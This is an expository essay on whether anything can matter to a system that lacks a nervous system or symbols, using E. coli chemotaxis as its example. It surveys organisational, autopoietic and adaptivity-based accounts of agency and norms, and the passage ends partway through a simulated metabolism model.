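# What Can Matter to a System Without a Nervous System or Symbols

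## The question, the bacterium and the basic terms

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims towards sugar, which is good for it. Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether the sugar therefore matters to the bacterium. Something matters to a system when it makes a difference for the better or worse from the system's own standpoint, and not only by an observer's standard. Few people doubt that things matter in this sense to a dog. A bacterium has no brain or nerves, and nobody supposes that it thinks in words, so it is a useful case for asking how much of what a dog has is needed for things to matter to a system. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes that philosophers have tended to start from human intentional action, which makes it difficult to say anything positive about simpler kinds of agency.

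The bacterium is also a useful example because biologists know in great detail how it finds the sugar. They call this behaviour chemotaxis, which means movement guided by the concentration of a chemical.

### How the cell climbs a gradient

Suppose a drop of galactose, a simple sugar, is spreading through still water, with a cell some distance away. The cell cannot steer towards the drop. About six helical filaments, called flagella, grow from its surface. *A Multi-Scale Approach to Modeling E. coli Chemotaxis* explains that a rotary motor at the base of each filament turns it, powered by a flow of protons across the membrane. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments gather into a bundle and push the cell along a gently curved path, which biologists call a run. When motors switch to clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell jerks about on the spot, which is called a tumble.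 The next run starts in a more or less random direction.

Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, gives an average run of about 1 second, an average tumble of about 0.1 second and a swimming speed of about 20 micrometres per second. A typical run therefore covers about 20 micrometres, or about eight body lengths at the mean cell length of 2.4 micrometres given in *Bacteria Optimize Tumble Bias to Strategically Navigate Surface Constraints*. These figures are only orders of magnitude. *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope* reports runs of 0.64 seconds, tumbles of 0.19 seconds and an average speed of 40 micrometres per second for 2,551 cells of a strain first tracked in 1972. It attributes the higher speed to differences in the growth or swimming medium and probably to broader sampling of the population.

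In plain water, runs and tumbles produce a random walk. In a gradient, runs that happen to go up it last longer, while runs down it keep their usual length, so the cell drifts upwards. The drift is slow, averaging 1.7 micrometres per second, about 8% of the swimming speed, in Berg's simulation of 100 cells over 10 minutes. In *Salmonella*, a related bacterium, the difference in run length appears on average but not in every cell. *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium* contrasts earlier pooled measurements, in which upward runs lasted about 1.5 times as long as downward ones, with measurements of 23 single cells, some of which showed no difference.

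Berg also explains that the cell detects changes in concentration over time rather than differences between its front and back. A swimming cell always absorbs more molecules in front than behind, so comparing its two ends would make every direction seem favourable. The cell compares the concentration over the last second with the concentration over the three seconds before that, giving the two periods equal weight. If the concentration has been rising, the difference is positive and the cell tends to keep running. At a constant concentration, high or low, the two cancel and its tendency to keep running does not change.

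In 1974, Brown and Berg used an enzyme to generate an attractant, glutamate, evenly throughout the water, so that its concentration rose over time but was the same everywhere at any moment. The cells had no gradient to follow, but they still made longer runs in whatever direction they were swimming.

The chemistry behind this starts at receptor proteins that span the cell membrane. *E. coli* has five types, and the one named Trg responds to galactose and ribose. For glucose there is a second route as well: Somavanshi, Ghosh and Sourjik (2016), in *Sugar Influx Sensing by the Phosphotransferase System of Escherichia coli*, describe how the machinery that carries glucose into the cell also signals to the chemotaxis pathway, so that the cell detects this sugar partly by taking it in. Hadjidemetriou, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanisms of E. coli chemotaxis signaling pathways visualized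 using cryoET*, set out the chain from receptor to motor:

1. Each receptor works together with an enzyme, CheA, which attaches a phosphate group to itself and passes it on to a small protein, CheY.
2. CheY with its phosphate binds to the flagellar motor and makes clockwise rotation, and hence a tumble, more likely.
3. Another protein, CheZ, keeps stripping the phosphate off CheY, so the signal fades unless CheA renews it.

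An attractant that binds to the receptor inhibits CheA. Less CheY then carries phosphate, tumbles become rarer and the run lasts longer.

The mechanism described so far would make a cell keep running wherever sugar was plentiful. The cell responds to change because of methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors. The enzyme CheR adds the tags, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them. More tags make CheA more active, which offsets the effect of the attractant, and CheA in turn speeds up CheB. Together, these effects return the pathway to its baseline after a disturbance. This adjustment is slow. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (Krembel, Colin and Sourjik, 2015) describes the tags as a short-term memory, with methylation in a swimming cell lagging a few seconds behind stimulation. CheA's activity therefore depends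 on both the current concentration, through the attractant on the receptors, and the concentration a moment ago, through the tags. Berg reports that the slower, negative part of the response disappears in mutants without CheR and CheB.

### Four claims about the sugar

It is easy to slide from this mechanism into talk of what the cell wants. Berg calls *E. coli* an "optimist", because good news lengthens its runs and bad news does not shorten them, and he suggests "happiness" as a name for the internal signal that sets the chance of a tumble. In Atlas of Science's *How bacteria swim* he writes of cells climbing towards chemicals if they "liked their taste". He is being playful, and the biology does not depend on it. But the same scene supports at least four different claims, and the playful wording runs them together:

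1. Sugar is good for the cell.
2. The cell is directed at sugar.
3. The cell represents sugar.
4. Sugar matters to the cell.

Sugar is good for the cell in the sense that the cell grows on it, and biologists can rank foods by the growth each one supports. But a cell can benefit from a substance without being directed at it. In the 1960s, Julius Adler found mutants that could feed on certain attractants but no longer swam towards them, as recounted in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010). Being directed at a substance does not guarantee a benefit either. Krembel and colleagues exposed bacteria to gradients of MeAsp, which is chemically related to the amino acid aspartate but which the bacteria do not metabolise. Cells with a fully working receptor still spread about twice as far up the gradient as down it.

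The claim that the cell is directed at sugar is a claim about its behaviour. Behaviour is goal-directed, in the sense used here, when it tends to reach or keep a certain state from varied starting points and despite disturbance. Chemotaxis fits this definition well. A cell can start anywhere in the gradient, facing any direction. Random collisions with water molecules can turn it by as much as 90 degrees within 10 seconds, and it resumes the climb. Methylation keeps the receptors sensitive across concentrations of the attractant MeAsp that span nearly four orders of magnitude.

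Does a cell that behaves like this represent sugar? A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be correct or mistaken about it. The methylation level is the obvious candidate, and *The Baffling Intelligence of a Single Cell*, a popular account of chemotaxis, treats it as a representation when it says that bacteria can model their surroundings in chemical form. Yet the last few paragraphs explained the whole process, from receptor to motor, without calling any state true or false. Brown and Berg's glutamate experiment leaves the question open. If the cell's internal signal stood for "I am swimming up a gradient", it was mistaken, because there was no gradient. If it stood for "the concentration has gone up", it was correct. If it stood for nothing and merely caused longer runs, it was neither. The runs were the same on all three readings, so the behaviour alone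 cannot show which is right.

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much the activity of CheA reveals about changes in concentration. A cell would need about 1 bit per run, the answer to one yes-or-no question, to tell whether it was heading up or down before each tumble. In shallow gradients it gets about a hundredth of a bit per second. If each one-second run is treated as a separate guess, a yes-or-no signal that weak would be right about 56 times in 100. Cells nevertheless climbed at about 66% of the highest speed that this much information allows. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024) puts the cell's information rate in shallow gradients at least a hundred times below the limit set by the physics of diffusion, and traces the shortfall to the cell's own signal processing. A defender of representation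 can answer that a poor representation still counts as one, while someone else may reply that a slight bias, repeated over many runs, is all there is to explain.

Even a clear case of representation would leave open whether sugar matters to the cell. The needle of a laboratory sugar meter represents a concentration and can misrepresent it, but nothing is better or worse for the meter when the needle moves. Opinions differ on whether this is also true of the bacterium. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, say the bacterium encounters glucose as an "object worth pursuing", a phrase they take from Kłóś and Płonka. Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, argues that bacteria have valence, meaning that a stimulus can be attractive, repellent or neutral for them, and she locates it in the processes that set the bias of the motors. She uses the word in a broad,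 functional sense. It can also mean felt pleasantness or unpleasantness, and evidence for functional valence is not automatically evidence for felt valence.

None of the four claims clearly entails the next. A theory may still connect them, and most theories in this field are attempts to do so. Some also skip a step, holding that sugar can matter to a cell that represents nothing.

### The thermostat

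A household thermostat is the standard comparison, because it too is goal-directed. It measures a room's temperature and switches on the heating when the reading falls below a set point, say 20 degrees, so it compensates if someone opens a window and the room cools.

*Bacterial chemotaxis* (2015) describes the return of the pathway to its baseline as integral feedback control, in which the correction keeps building for as long as any error remains. Engineers build the same scheme into industrial temperature controllers. But the cell's feedback holds steady the activity of CheA, not the supply of sugar. The baseline of CheA, unlike "20 degrees", is therefore not a state of the world that the system brings about. If the cell has a goal regarding sugar, that goal belongs to the behaviour of the whole cell in its surroundings.

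The more important difference is who chose the target. A norm is a standard by which a process can succeed or fail. If the thermostat's sensor reads three degrees too high, the room stays cold and the device has failed, but only by the householder's standard. If the householder turns the dial to 15, the same cold room counts as a success. An own goal is a goal or norm fixed by what the system itself is or does, and not by a designer, a user or an observer. On the usual view, the thermostat has no own goal. It does have an ascribed goal, which is a goal an observer attributes to a system because doing so describes or predicts its behaviour. For example, a visitor who knows nothing about wiring can predict much of what the thermostat does by supposing that it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees.

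A goal that we ascribe to a system may also be the system's own. People ascribe goals to each other and are often right about what the other person is after. The dispute about *E. coli* is whether the cell has "getting to the sugar" as a goal in the same way, or whether ascribing that goal is only a handy way to predict where the cell will go. No person set the cell's baseline, which depends on the balance between CheR and CheB, two enzymes that the cell makes. That looks like a reason to credit the cell with a goal of its own. But the cell inherited the genes for those enzymes from ancestors shaped by natural selection, and one might think that selection plays the role of a designer here, or that something is a target only if someone chose it. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, report that many people see agency as a property of living systems that comes from a special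 causal power those systems have over themselves. Their own account starts from hierarchical structure and control.

### Nerves, symbols and five positions

A system is non-neural if it has no nervous system, that is, no network of living nerve cells. It is non-symbolic if it works without symbols, which are separate signs, such as words or the terms of an equation, that stand for things and combine according to rules. *E. coli* and thermostats are non-neural and non-symbolic.

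An artificial neural network is also non-neural, despite its name. It is a mathematical model, usually run as software, in which many simple units pass numbers to one another through connections of adjustable strength. Nerve cells inspired the design, but the network contains none, and a similar flow of information does not make it a nervous system. The same caution applies to bacteria. Lyon notes that some researchers have compared the bacterium to an artificial neural network, and that others have called its cluster of receptors a "nanobrain". It is less clear whether a network is non-symbolic, because a language model computes internally with numbers but takes in and produces text, which consists of symbols.

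Five positions compete over what such systems can have.

- On the organisational account, and on related views that speak of autopoiesis (self-production) and adaptivity, norms and goals come from the way a system's parts and processes keep one another in existence, so that sugar can matter to a cell that would run down without it.
- A second group holds that having a goal consists in showing the right pattern of behaviour, whatever the system is made of and whether or not it has to keep itself alive.
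- Others look to history and hold that a trait's purpose is its selected function, the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the past.
- Those who tie goals to representation reply that a system has a goal only if some state inside it stands for the outcome it is to bring about.
- Finally, some hold that nothing can be better or worse from a system's own standpoint unless the system feels, or at least has a nervous system of the kind that they think feeling needs.

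## The view that things matter to whatever must maintain itself

The organisational account starts from the fact that a bacterium must feed and repair itself or soon fall apart, whereas a stone persists without doing anything. Its defenders argue that if a system exists only through its own activity, that activity can succeed or fail, and things in its surroundings can help or harm it whether or not anybody is watching. On this view, sugar matters to *E. coli* because the cell has to keep itself going and uses sugar to do so. The argument goes back to the eighteenth century, and later writers have corrected it several times.

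### Kant's organisms and Jonas's metabolism

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant called organisms "natural purposes" and said that such a thing is "cause and effect of itself". A tree, for example, produces its leaves, but the leaves also keep the tree alive, and repeatedly stripping them off would kill it. In a watch, one wheel moves another without producing it, and the watch cannot replace a lost wheel. In an organism, as Kant describes it, each part exists through the others and for their sake, and the parts also produce one another. He distinguished this inner purposiveness from mere usefulness. Rivers are useful for shipping, but Kant denied that they exist for that purpose.

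Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, describe Kant's position on purposes in organisms as an unstable middle one. Human beings cannot explain organisms by mechanical causes alone, so they have to think of them in terms of purposes, but they cannot know whether the purposes belong to the organisms or only to human thinking. Many later biologists took the simpler view that purposes are a convenient fiction that a causal description can always replace. On this view, an organism has only the goals that people ascribe to it.

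The philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) thought that organisms have purposes. He traced them to metabolism, the chemical turnover by which a living thing takes in matter, builds itself out of it and expels the rest. A cell constantly replaces its molecules yet remains the same cell, so its identity must lie in its form rather than in its particular matter, and that form lasts only as long as the exchange of matter continues. Jonas concluded that organisms are "things whose existence is their own achievement". Unlike a stone, which continues to exist unless something intervenes, an organism must do certain things to continue existing, and it may fail to do them. Jonas argued that existing is, in that sense, the organism's goal. He added that metabolism makes an organism both free and needy, since it does not depend on any particular molecules but always needs new ones.

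Jonas also had an argument from experience. He held that each of us knows what it is to strive to stay alive, and that we recognise the same striving in other creatures, down to bacteria that swim away from a harmful chemical. In his words, "life can only be known by life". Weber and Varela think this argument is indispensable, and that it can give purposes a place in nature only when combined with the science of self-organisation. It looks weaker than his argument from metabolism. We feel our own striving, but whether a bacterium has anything similar is the point in dispute. Our recognition of striving is also unreliable. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and most of them described the shapes as chasing or fleeing each other. If the organisational account is to persuade anyone who doubts that bacteria strive, the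 argument from metabolism has to work without the argument from experience.

### Self-production and a point of view

Jonas had no scientific theory of how a thing could produce itself. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed one in the early 1970s and called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually produces its own components and marks itself off as a unit. For example, a cell's metabolism makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's ingredients from drifting away. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars and relies on outsiders to build and repair it.

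Maturana and Varela at first held that living systems have no purposes of their own and that observers bring purposes into the description. Someone can therefore accept their theory of autopoiesis, which says that cells produce themselves, and still deny that anything matters to cells. Varela later changed his mind. In a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber, published after his death, he argued that things do matter to systems that produce themselves.

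Weber and Varela argue, roughly, that an organism produces itself and so establishes an identity that does not depend on how an observer divides up the scene. In doing so, it also settles what is outside it. Because the organism would perish without a supply of matter, some things outside sustain it and others threaten it. It therefore has a perspective on its surroundings, in which things have value according to how they affect its continued existence. Weber and Varela conclude that organisms really are subjects with purposes, and that their values arise from staying alive.

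The philosopher Evan Thompson used sucrose to illustrate the idea in a 2004 discussion of an example of Varela's. Sucrose is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it, so a chemist who studied the molecule alone would not discover its significance for a bacterium. This seems right, but it shows only that sugar is good for the cell. Weber and Varela further claim that sugar has value from the cell's own point of view, relying on Jonas's thought that the cell's existence is at stake in what it does. Whether a condition of survival can support this claim is contested.

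### Why more sugar is better than enough sugar

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist sympathetic to the project, pointed out a gap in this reasoning in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005). Self-production either continues or stops. If it is the only source of norms, there is only one norm, which the organism meets completely until it dies. Di Paolo's example is an organism falling from a cliff. Its metabolism keeps working on the way down, so by the standard of autopoiesis the fall is not bad for it until it lands. By the same standard, being hungry or ill would be no worse than being fed and healthy, as long as the organism survived.

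It does not help to add that organisms are robust, meaning they can withstand many disturbances. A thick cell wall may keep a cell intact under pressure but respond the same way whether the pressure is nearing the breaking point or easing off.

What is missing, according to Di Paolo, is adaptivity. Every self-maintaining system has a range of conditions within which it continues to exist, its viability, and this range has a limit. A system is adaptive if, in at least some circumstances, it can regulate its own states and its relation to its surroundings so that, when it comes close enough to the limit:

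1. it distinguishes between tendencies that lead towards the limit and tendencies that lead away from it, and acts on them differently; and
2. as a result, it turns tendencies of the first sort into tendencies of the second, or at least brings them closer to that, and so avoids crossing the limit.

Suppose a cell dies if it takes up less than 10 units of sugar a minute. By the standard of bare autopoiesis, a place where it gets 30 units a minute is as good as one where it gets 60, because the cell survives in both. Now suppose its uptake is 30 and falling by 2 units every minute, so it will reach the limit in ten minutes. An adaptive cell responds to the fall while it is still well fed, and responds differently when uptake is rising. By the standard its own regulation applies, the falling trend is worse and the rising one better, although the cell is alive in both cases. Moving from 30 to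 60 is an improvement by this standard because it takes the cell further from the limit. More sugar is not necessarily always better, since the definition of adaptivity covers only states close enough to the limit for the cell to register where they are heading.

Adaptivity also gives behaviour distinct phases. In Di Paolo's account, an action begins when the organism senses a negative tendency, builds up as the adaptive mechanism starts to work, culminates when the tendency reverses, and ends when the mechanism switches off. A falling organism that can spread its wings may complete all four phases, while one that can do nothing about the fall never gets past the first.

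This account leads to the idea its defenders call sense-making. Di Paolo and Thompson, in *The Enactive Approach*, define it as behaviour in relation to norms that the system itself brings about through its adaptive self-maintenance. Because the system registers its conditions as better or worse, its encounters with the world become good or bad for it. They regard this as the most basic kind of cognition. On their view, the cell only has to respond to the sugar in a way that reflects its need to keep going, and need not represent the sugar.

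The argument depends on what "register" means, since a thermostat also responds differently to rising and falling temperatures. Defenders of the view reply that a thermostat would last just as long in a cold room as in a warm one, so its readings have no connection to its survival, whereas an adaptive cell's responses do. But this reply relies on self-maintenance as well as adaptivity, so adaptivity alone does not explain why things matter. It explains how things can matter more or less to a system that must maintain itself to continue existing.

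### Three conditions for being an agent

Di Paolo's amendment explains how a cell's situation can be better or worse, but not when the cell is doing something about it rather than having something happen to it. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde tried to draw that distinction. They found existing definitions of agency too loose. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their standard textbook of artificial intelligence, define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. Barandiaran and his colleagues started instead from the ordinary idea of a system that does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, and drew three conditions from it.

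**Individuality.** An agent has to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A table, a pen, a computer and a lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Following Jonas, Barandiaran and colleagues say that an artefact's identity depends on people, while an organism has an identity of its own. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This regress shows that some observer must have an identity of its own, but not that a bacterium does. To support that claim, Barandiaran and colleagues point out that a cell continually rebuilds itself and its boundary.

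**Interactional asymmetry.** An agent is a source of activity, and this turns out to be hard to state. One might say that the agent supplies the energy. But a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and controls its flight with very small movements, and gliding is surely something the bird does. One might look instead for statistical evidence that changes in the agent come before changes in the environment. But a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in almost the same way, except for a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for a condition that they describe as weaker than causation, and express it in three equations:

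- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p is a subset of Q

Here S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. The first equation gives the rate at which the agent changes, and the second the rate at which the environment changes. Each rate depends on both states. Q stands for all the conditions under which the two interact, such as the presence of solid ground under a diver's feet. The first two equations keep the same form if agent and environment are swapped. The third breaks this symmetry because in it the state of the agent brings about a change (Δp) in some of the conditions of the interaction during some interval T, and no matching equation gives the environment this role.

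In the diver's case, muscle movements change S. This removes the contact with the ground, which is part of p, and gravity then produces nearly all the motion. The same movements in the middle of a field would only produce a hop, because the rest of Q would be different. In the bacterium's case, the authors point to changes in how often the flagella reverse their direction of rotation. By running or tumbling, the cell changes which sugar it meets next, though it does not control where the sugar is.

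A critic could object that p is just another variable, which could be added to the description of the agent or the environment to restore the symmetry. Barandiaran and colleagues answer that some conditions, such as the diver's position relative to the cliff edge, cannot be treated this way. They also concede that their account of modulation is incomplete. An environment can change the conditions of an interaction too, since a gust of wind could push the diver off. They answer that this happens by accident, whereas an agent does it systematically and repeatedly. The asymmetry is therefore a pattern over time, and a single movement may not reveal it.

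**Normativity.** The system must generate a norm that its activity can meet or fail to meet. An organism can fail to find food, for example, whereas a planet cannot violate the law of gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues derive the norm for a minimal living system from self-maintenance. The system disintegrates unless certain reactions happen at certain rates and certain external conditions hold. They call a change in the system's interaction with its environment "modulation", and they call it "regulation" when the system makes the change to satisfy a norm.

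Together, these conditions define an agent as a self-sustaining organisation that adaptively regulates its interaction with the environment according to norms set by what it needs to continue existing. The table shows how the authors apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source of the interaction? | Does the interaction answer to its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
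|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| A cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the result benefits the cell | No |
| A person with a Parkinsonian tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas fails the first requirement because only the walls of its container hold it together. In passive osmosis, water crosses a cell's membrane because of a difference in concentration. This may help the cell, but the cell does nothing to cause it. The person's own body produces the tremor and supplies its energy, but the tremor doesn't serve any of the person's norms.

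On this account, a thing can matter to a system that is not acting at all. A kitten's body has to stay within a certain temperature range, so being warmed by its mother satisfies one of the kitten's own norms, even though only the mother is acting. Mattering requires individuality and normativity, and agency also requires asymmetry.

The bacterium passes all three tests, but the case covers only chemotaxis that depends on metabolism. Researchers long studied bacterial chemotaxis on the assumption that hungry and well-fed cells respond in the same way, but Di Paolo and Thompson report that this assumption often fails. Barandiaran and colleagues add in a note that regulation must come from the system as a whole. They count a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest as an external constraint on the agent. If the enzymes CheR and CheB restored the same baseline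 whether or not the cell was starving, the pathway would look like such a subsystem, even though it is inside the cell and usually helps to feed it. By this standard, the textbook example of *E. coli* swimming towards galactose is not automatically a case of agency. It depends on how far the cell's metabolism influences its swimming, which experiments must determine.

Failure raises another difficulty for their full definition, which counts a change in the interaction as adaptive only if it contributes to maintaining some of the processes that make up the system. *E. coli* climbs gradients of MeAsp, which it cannot use as food, with exactly the same machinery it uses to climb gradients of food. Taken literally, the definition implies that the cell is not an agent when it climbs a MeAsp gradient. It would be more natural to say that the cell is acting but making a mistake, especially as they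 want norms to be things an agent can fail to meet. They could repair the definition by asking what the regulation tends to contribute in the cell's usual surroundings, but they would then need to define "usual".

Barandiaran and colleagues say that, to the bacterium, the environment is only a succession of rising and falling intensities. In their account, the cell has no access to its own movements through space, and the fact that it is swimming in a spatial gradient is irrelevant from its point of view. This fits Brown and Berg's experiment, in which they raised the concentration of glutamate everywhere at once and the cells swam as if they were climbing a gradient. If the cell has a standpoint, it includes increases and decreases in intensity but no sense of location.

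### Parts that maintain one another

Everything so far relies on the idea that a cell maintains itself, which a sceptic may suspect is only a flattering description of some chemistry. Defenders of the account have proposed two ways to make that idea precise.

Di Paolo and Thompson describe a test for what they call operational closure. A scientist observes several processes, interferes with them one at a time, and draws an arrow from one to another whenever stopping the first also stops the second. She doesn't draw an arrow if the first only influences the second. For example, turning a thermostat's dial only changes a room's temperature, but unplugging the air conditioning stops the temperature from being regulated, so only the second effect counts. A set of processes has operational closure if each one receives an arrow from another member and sends an arrow to another member. In a cell,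 an arrow runs from the membrane to the reactions inside it, because without the membrane the catalysts would drift apart. Another runs from the reactions to the membrane, because they supply the material for its repair.

Di Paolo and Thompson defend the claim that an organism's boundaries are its own by arguing that the loop of processes exists independently of the scientist's interests. Her interests affect which processes she looks at, so she may miss the loop, but they do not create it. A loop that is closed in their sense can still depend on things outside it. A plant needs sunlight, for example, but the sun remains outside the loop because it does not depend on the plant.

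Closure alone is too easy to achieve. It occurs, for instance, in cellular automata, simple grid-based computer programs in which each square may keep its state only because its neighbours keep theirs. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore also require precariousness, which means that each process in the network would run down without the others' support. A cell is always decaying, and its processes continually hold off one another's decay. They see this as the reason a cell cannot rest in a stable state and has to keep drawing on the world outside.

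The philosopher of biology Matteo Mossio and his colleagues describe the same circularity in terms of constraints, a version he and Maël Montévil set out in 2015. A constraint channels a process without being altered by it in the time the process takes. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged, whereas the substances that react are used up. Over a longer period the enzyme decays, and the cell has to replace it. Closure of constraints exists when each constraint in a set depends on at least one other for its production or repair, and helps to produce or repair at least one other.

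A cell membrane loses lipids, so it needs enzymes that help make new ones. These enzymes need the membrane to keep them and their raw materials together. They also need ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins, and ribosomes need the membrane and a range of enzymes. The cell also depends on sugar for energy and material, but sugar is not one of the constraints, because it changes as it passes through the system.

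The difference between processes and constraints explains why someone who holds this view need not say that rain matters to the water cycle. Water evaporates from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs back to the sea in rivers. Each stage depends on another, but the constraints that channel the water, such as mountains and the heat of the sun, do not depend on the cycle for their existence in the way that an enzyme depends on a cell. The water cycle is therefore a loop of processes without closure of constraints.

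This approach also yields an account of functions. In a 2009 paper, Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno argued that a part's function is what it contributes to maintaining the organisation that maintains the part. The lipid-making enzyme's function is to help renew the membrane, and it can do this badly. The standard for judging its performance comes from the cell's present organisation, regardless of the cell's ancestry.

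These authors take agency to consist of the functions that deal with the outside world. A white blood cell pursuing a bacterium, a plant growing towards the light and a rabbit looking for food are all agents, because their organisation makes this behaviour possible and the behaviour helps maintain that organisation. This suggests an answer to the worry about who set the baseline of the chemotaxis pathway. The cell makes CheR and CheB, which help it reach the sugar it uses to make more of them. Where the genes for them came from is a separate question. But a cell in well-stirred broth has food all around it and can live without chemotaxis, so how much CheR and CheB contribute to maintaining the cell depends on where it is.

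The two versions differ in how far they extend beyond living things. Mossio and his colleagues present agency as a biological phenomenon and contrast organisms with machines, whose purposes come from the people who make and use them. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that agency does not require life, though they treat life as sufficient for it, at least where an organism must regulate its interactions to survive. Their self-sustaining network could consist of patterns of brain activity, habits or social practices, and its norms could concern the survival of a habit rather than a body. Their version can therefore make sense of behaviour that does not help the organism survive, such as a harmful habit, and it leaves open whether a machine could be an agent.

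### Barandiaran's restatement of 2025

The most recent full statement of this view is Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025). Barandiaran, who co-wrote the 2009 paper, lists the same three conditions and announces no revision, but he reaches them differently and gives one of them a stronger name.

He now begins with the ways things persist. Once conservative structures such as rocks, atoms and planetary systems have formed, physical forces hold them together, and they can stay as they are indefinitely. Dissipative structures, such as whirlpools and hurricanes, exist only while energy and matter flow through them. Bénard cells are a well-known example. When one heats a thin layer of liquid from below, the heat at first spreads upwards, but above a certain point the liquid organises itself into a pattern of circulating currents. No outside instruction sets the pattern, and the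 pattern helps to keep the molecules moving in the way that sustains it.

Bénard cells and tornadoes maintain themselves in a minimal sense, so they might seem to be counterexamples to the claim that things matter to whatever must maintain itself. Barandiaran denies that they are full agents, for two reasons. When conditions change, a tornado disappears, and "there is nothing it can do in order to 'survive'". These systems also lack parts with different functions. Every molecule in a Bénard cell contributes in much the same way, whereas an enzyme and a membrane in a living cell contribute differently. He reserves the term organisational emergence for systems whose parts differ in function and together sustain the whole. But he allows intermediate cases and describes the transition as continuous. If mattering depends on this kind of organisation, it may have no sharp lower limit either.

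His simplest example of such a system is an imaginary protocell, a chemical precursor of living cells, with three reactions:

- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

F is food from outside and W is waste. A turns into B, B turns into C, and C combines with food to make two units of A, so the cycle renews its own ingredients. It also produces M, the molecules of the membrane, which surrounds the reactions and controls how fast food enters and waste leaves, so the network makes the boundary that constrains it. Norms for the parts follow from how they depend on each other. The reaction that uses B has to produce M fast enough to replace the membrane molecules that decay. The membrane has to let food in slowly enough that the protocell doesn't burst, but fast enough to keep the cycle going. Other researchers can calculate such limits in protocells they have simulated.

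Barandiaran now calls the condition of interactional asymmetry "causal asymmetry." In 2009 he and his co-authors had deliberately chosen something weaker than causation. He now attributes a specific form of causation to agents and makes work, in the physical sense, central to it. Agents channel energy to do work, the work helps to build constraints, and the constraints let them channel energy again. This ties agency closely to closure of constraints. It also revives the problem of the gliding bird, whose flight depends mostly on energy from the wind, unless the small movements of its wings count as all the work that agency requires. Barandiaran says that a tornado shows a genuine causal asymmetry because of the destruction it causes, so this condition does little on its own to distinguish agents from weather systems.

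He illustrates a specific form of causation by comparing an organism with a sieve. The size of the holes explains why fine flour ends up on one side and lumps on the other, and following each particle would add little. Similarly, he argues, the organisation of a cell selects among countless small fluctuations and channels them into behaviour that meets the cell's needs, so an explanation has to mention that organisation. He accepts that the organisation is nothing more than the cell's constituents and all the relations between them. The comparison makes a good case against dismissing talk of agents as a mere shortcut. It does less to show that anything matters to agents, because a sieve's structure explains how flour is sorted and yet nothing matters to the sieve. The protocell differs from the sieve in that its continued existence depends on what it lets through, which is the point Jonas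 made about metabolism.

Barandiaran writes that a bacterium is acting when it propels itself towards more food, and that it has compelling "reasons" to do so (the quotation marks are his). He adds that protocells, bacteria and plants are a long way from having genuine intentions.

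## How a norm can be computed for a simulated cell

In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) turned the organisational claim into a calculation. They wrote an equation for a very simple metabolism, worked out the conditions under which the simulated cell survives, and used these conditions to judge whether the cell's movements were right or wrong for it.

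The term "essential variables" comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. He used it for quantities, such as temperature or water content, that an organism must keep within limits to stay alive. If each variable has its own axis on a graph, the survivable combinations form a region, and behaviour is adaptive as long as it keeps the organism inside that region. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) still treats Ashby's variables as specifying the limits an organism must stay within.

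Barandiaran and Egbert had two complaints about how modellers used this picture. The first, similar to Di Paolo's complaint about bare autopoiesis, was that a single boundary leaves no room for a system to fail a little and recover. They thought Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity was the best available answer, but it does not specify how close to the limit counts as "sufficiently close" or how to measure a tendency.

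Their second complaint was that modellers often set the limits by hand. A programmer might decide that a simulated animal dies below 20 units of water and then study how it searches for a pond. Because the programmer chose the limit, the model cannot show how an animal could have a norm of its own. Other modellers derived limits from metabolism but left out behaviour. Barandiaran and Egbert wanted to derive the limit and test the cell's behaviour against it in the same model.

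### A metabolism in one equation

The model has two quantities. A is the concentration of all the chemicals that make up the cell's metabolism, treated as if they were one substance. F is the concentration of everything the metabolism needs from outside, which we can call food. There are two reactions:

- 2A + F ⇌ 3A
- A → waste

In the first, A helps to turn food into more A. The double arrow means that the reaction also runs backwards. In the second, A decays. Together they give the rate at which A changes:

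dA/dt = −(k_b/6)A³ + (k_f/2)FA² − k_d A

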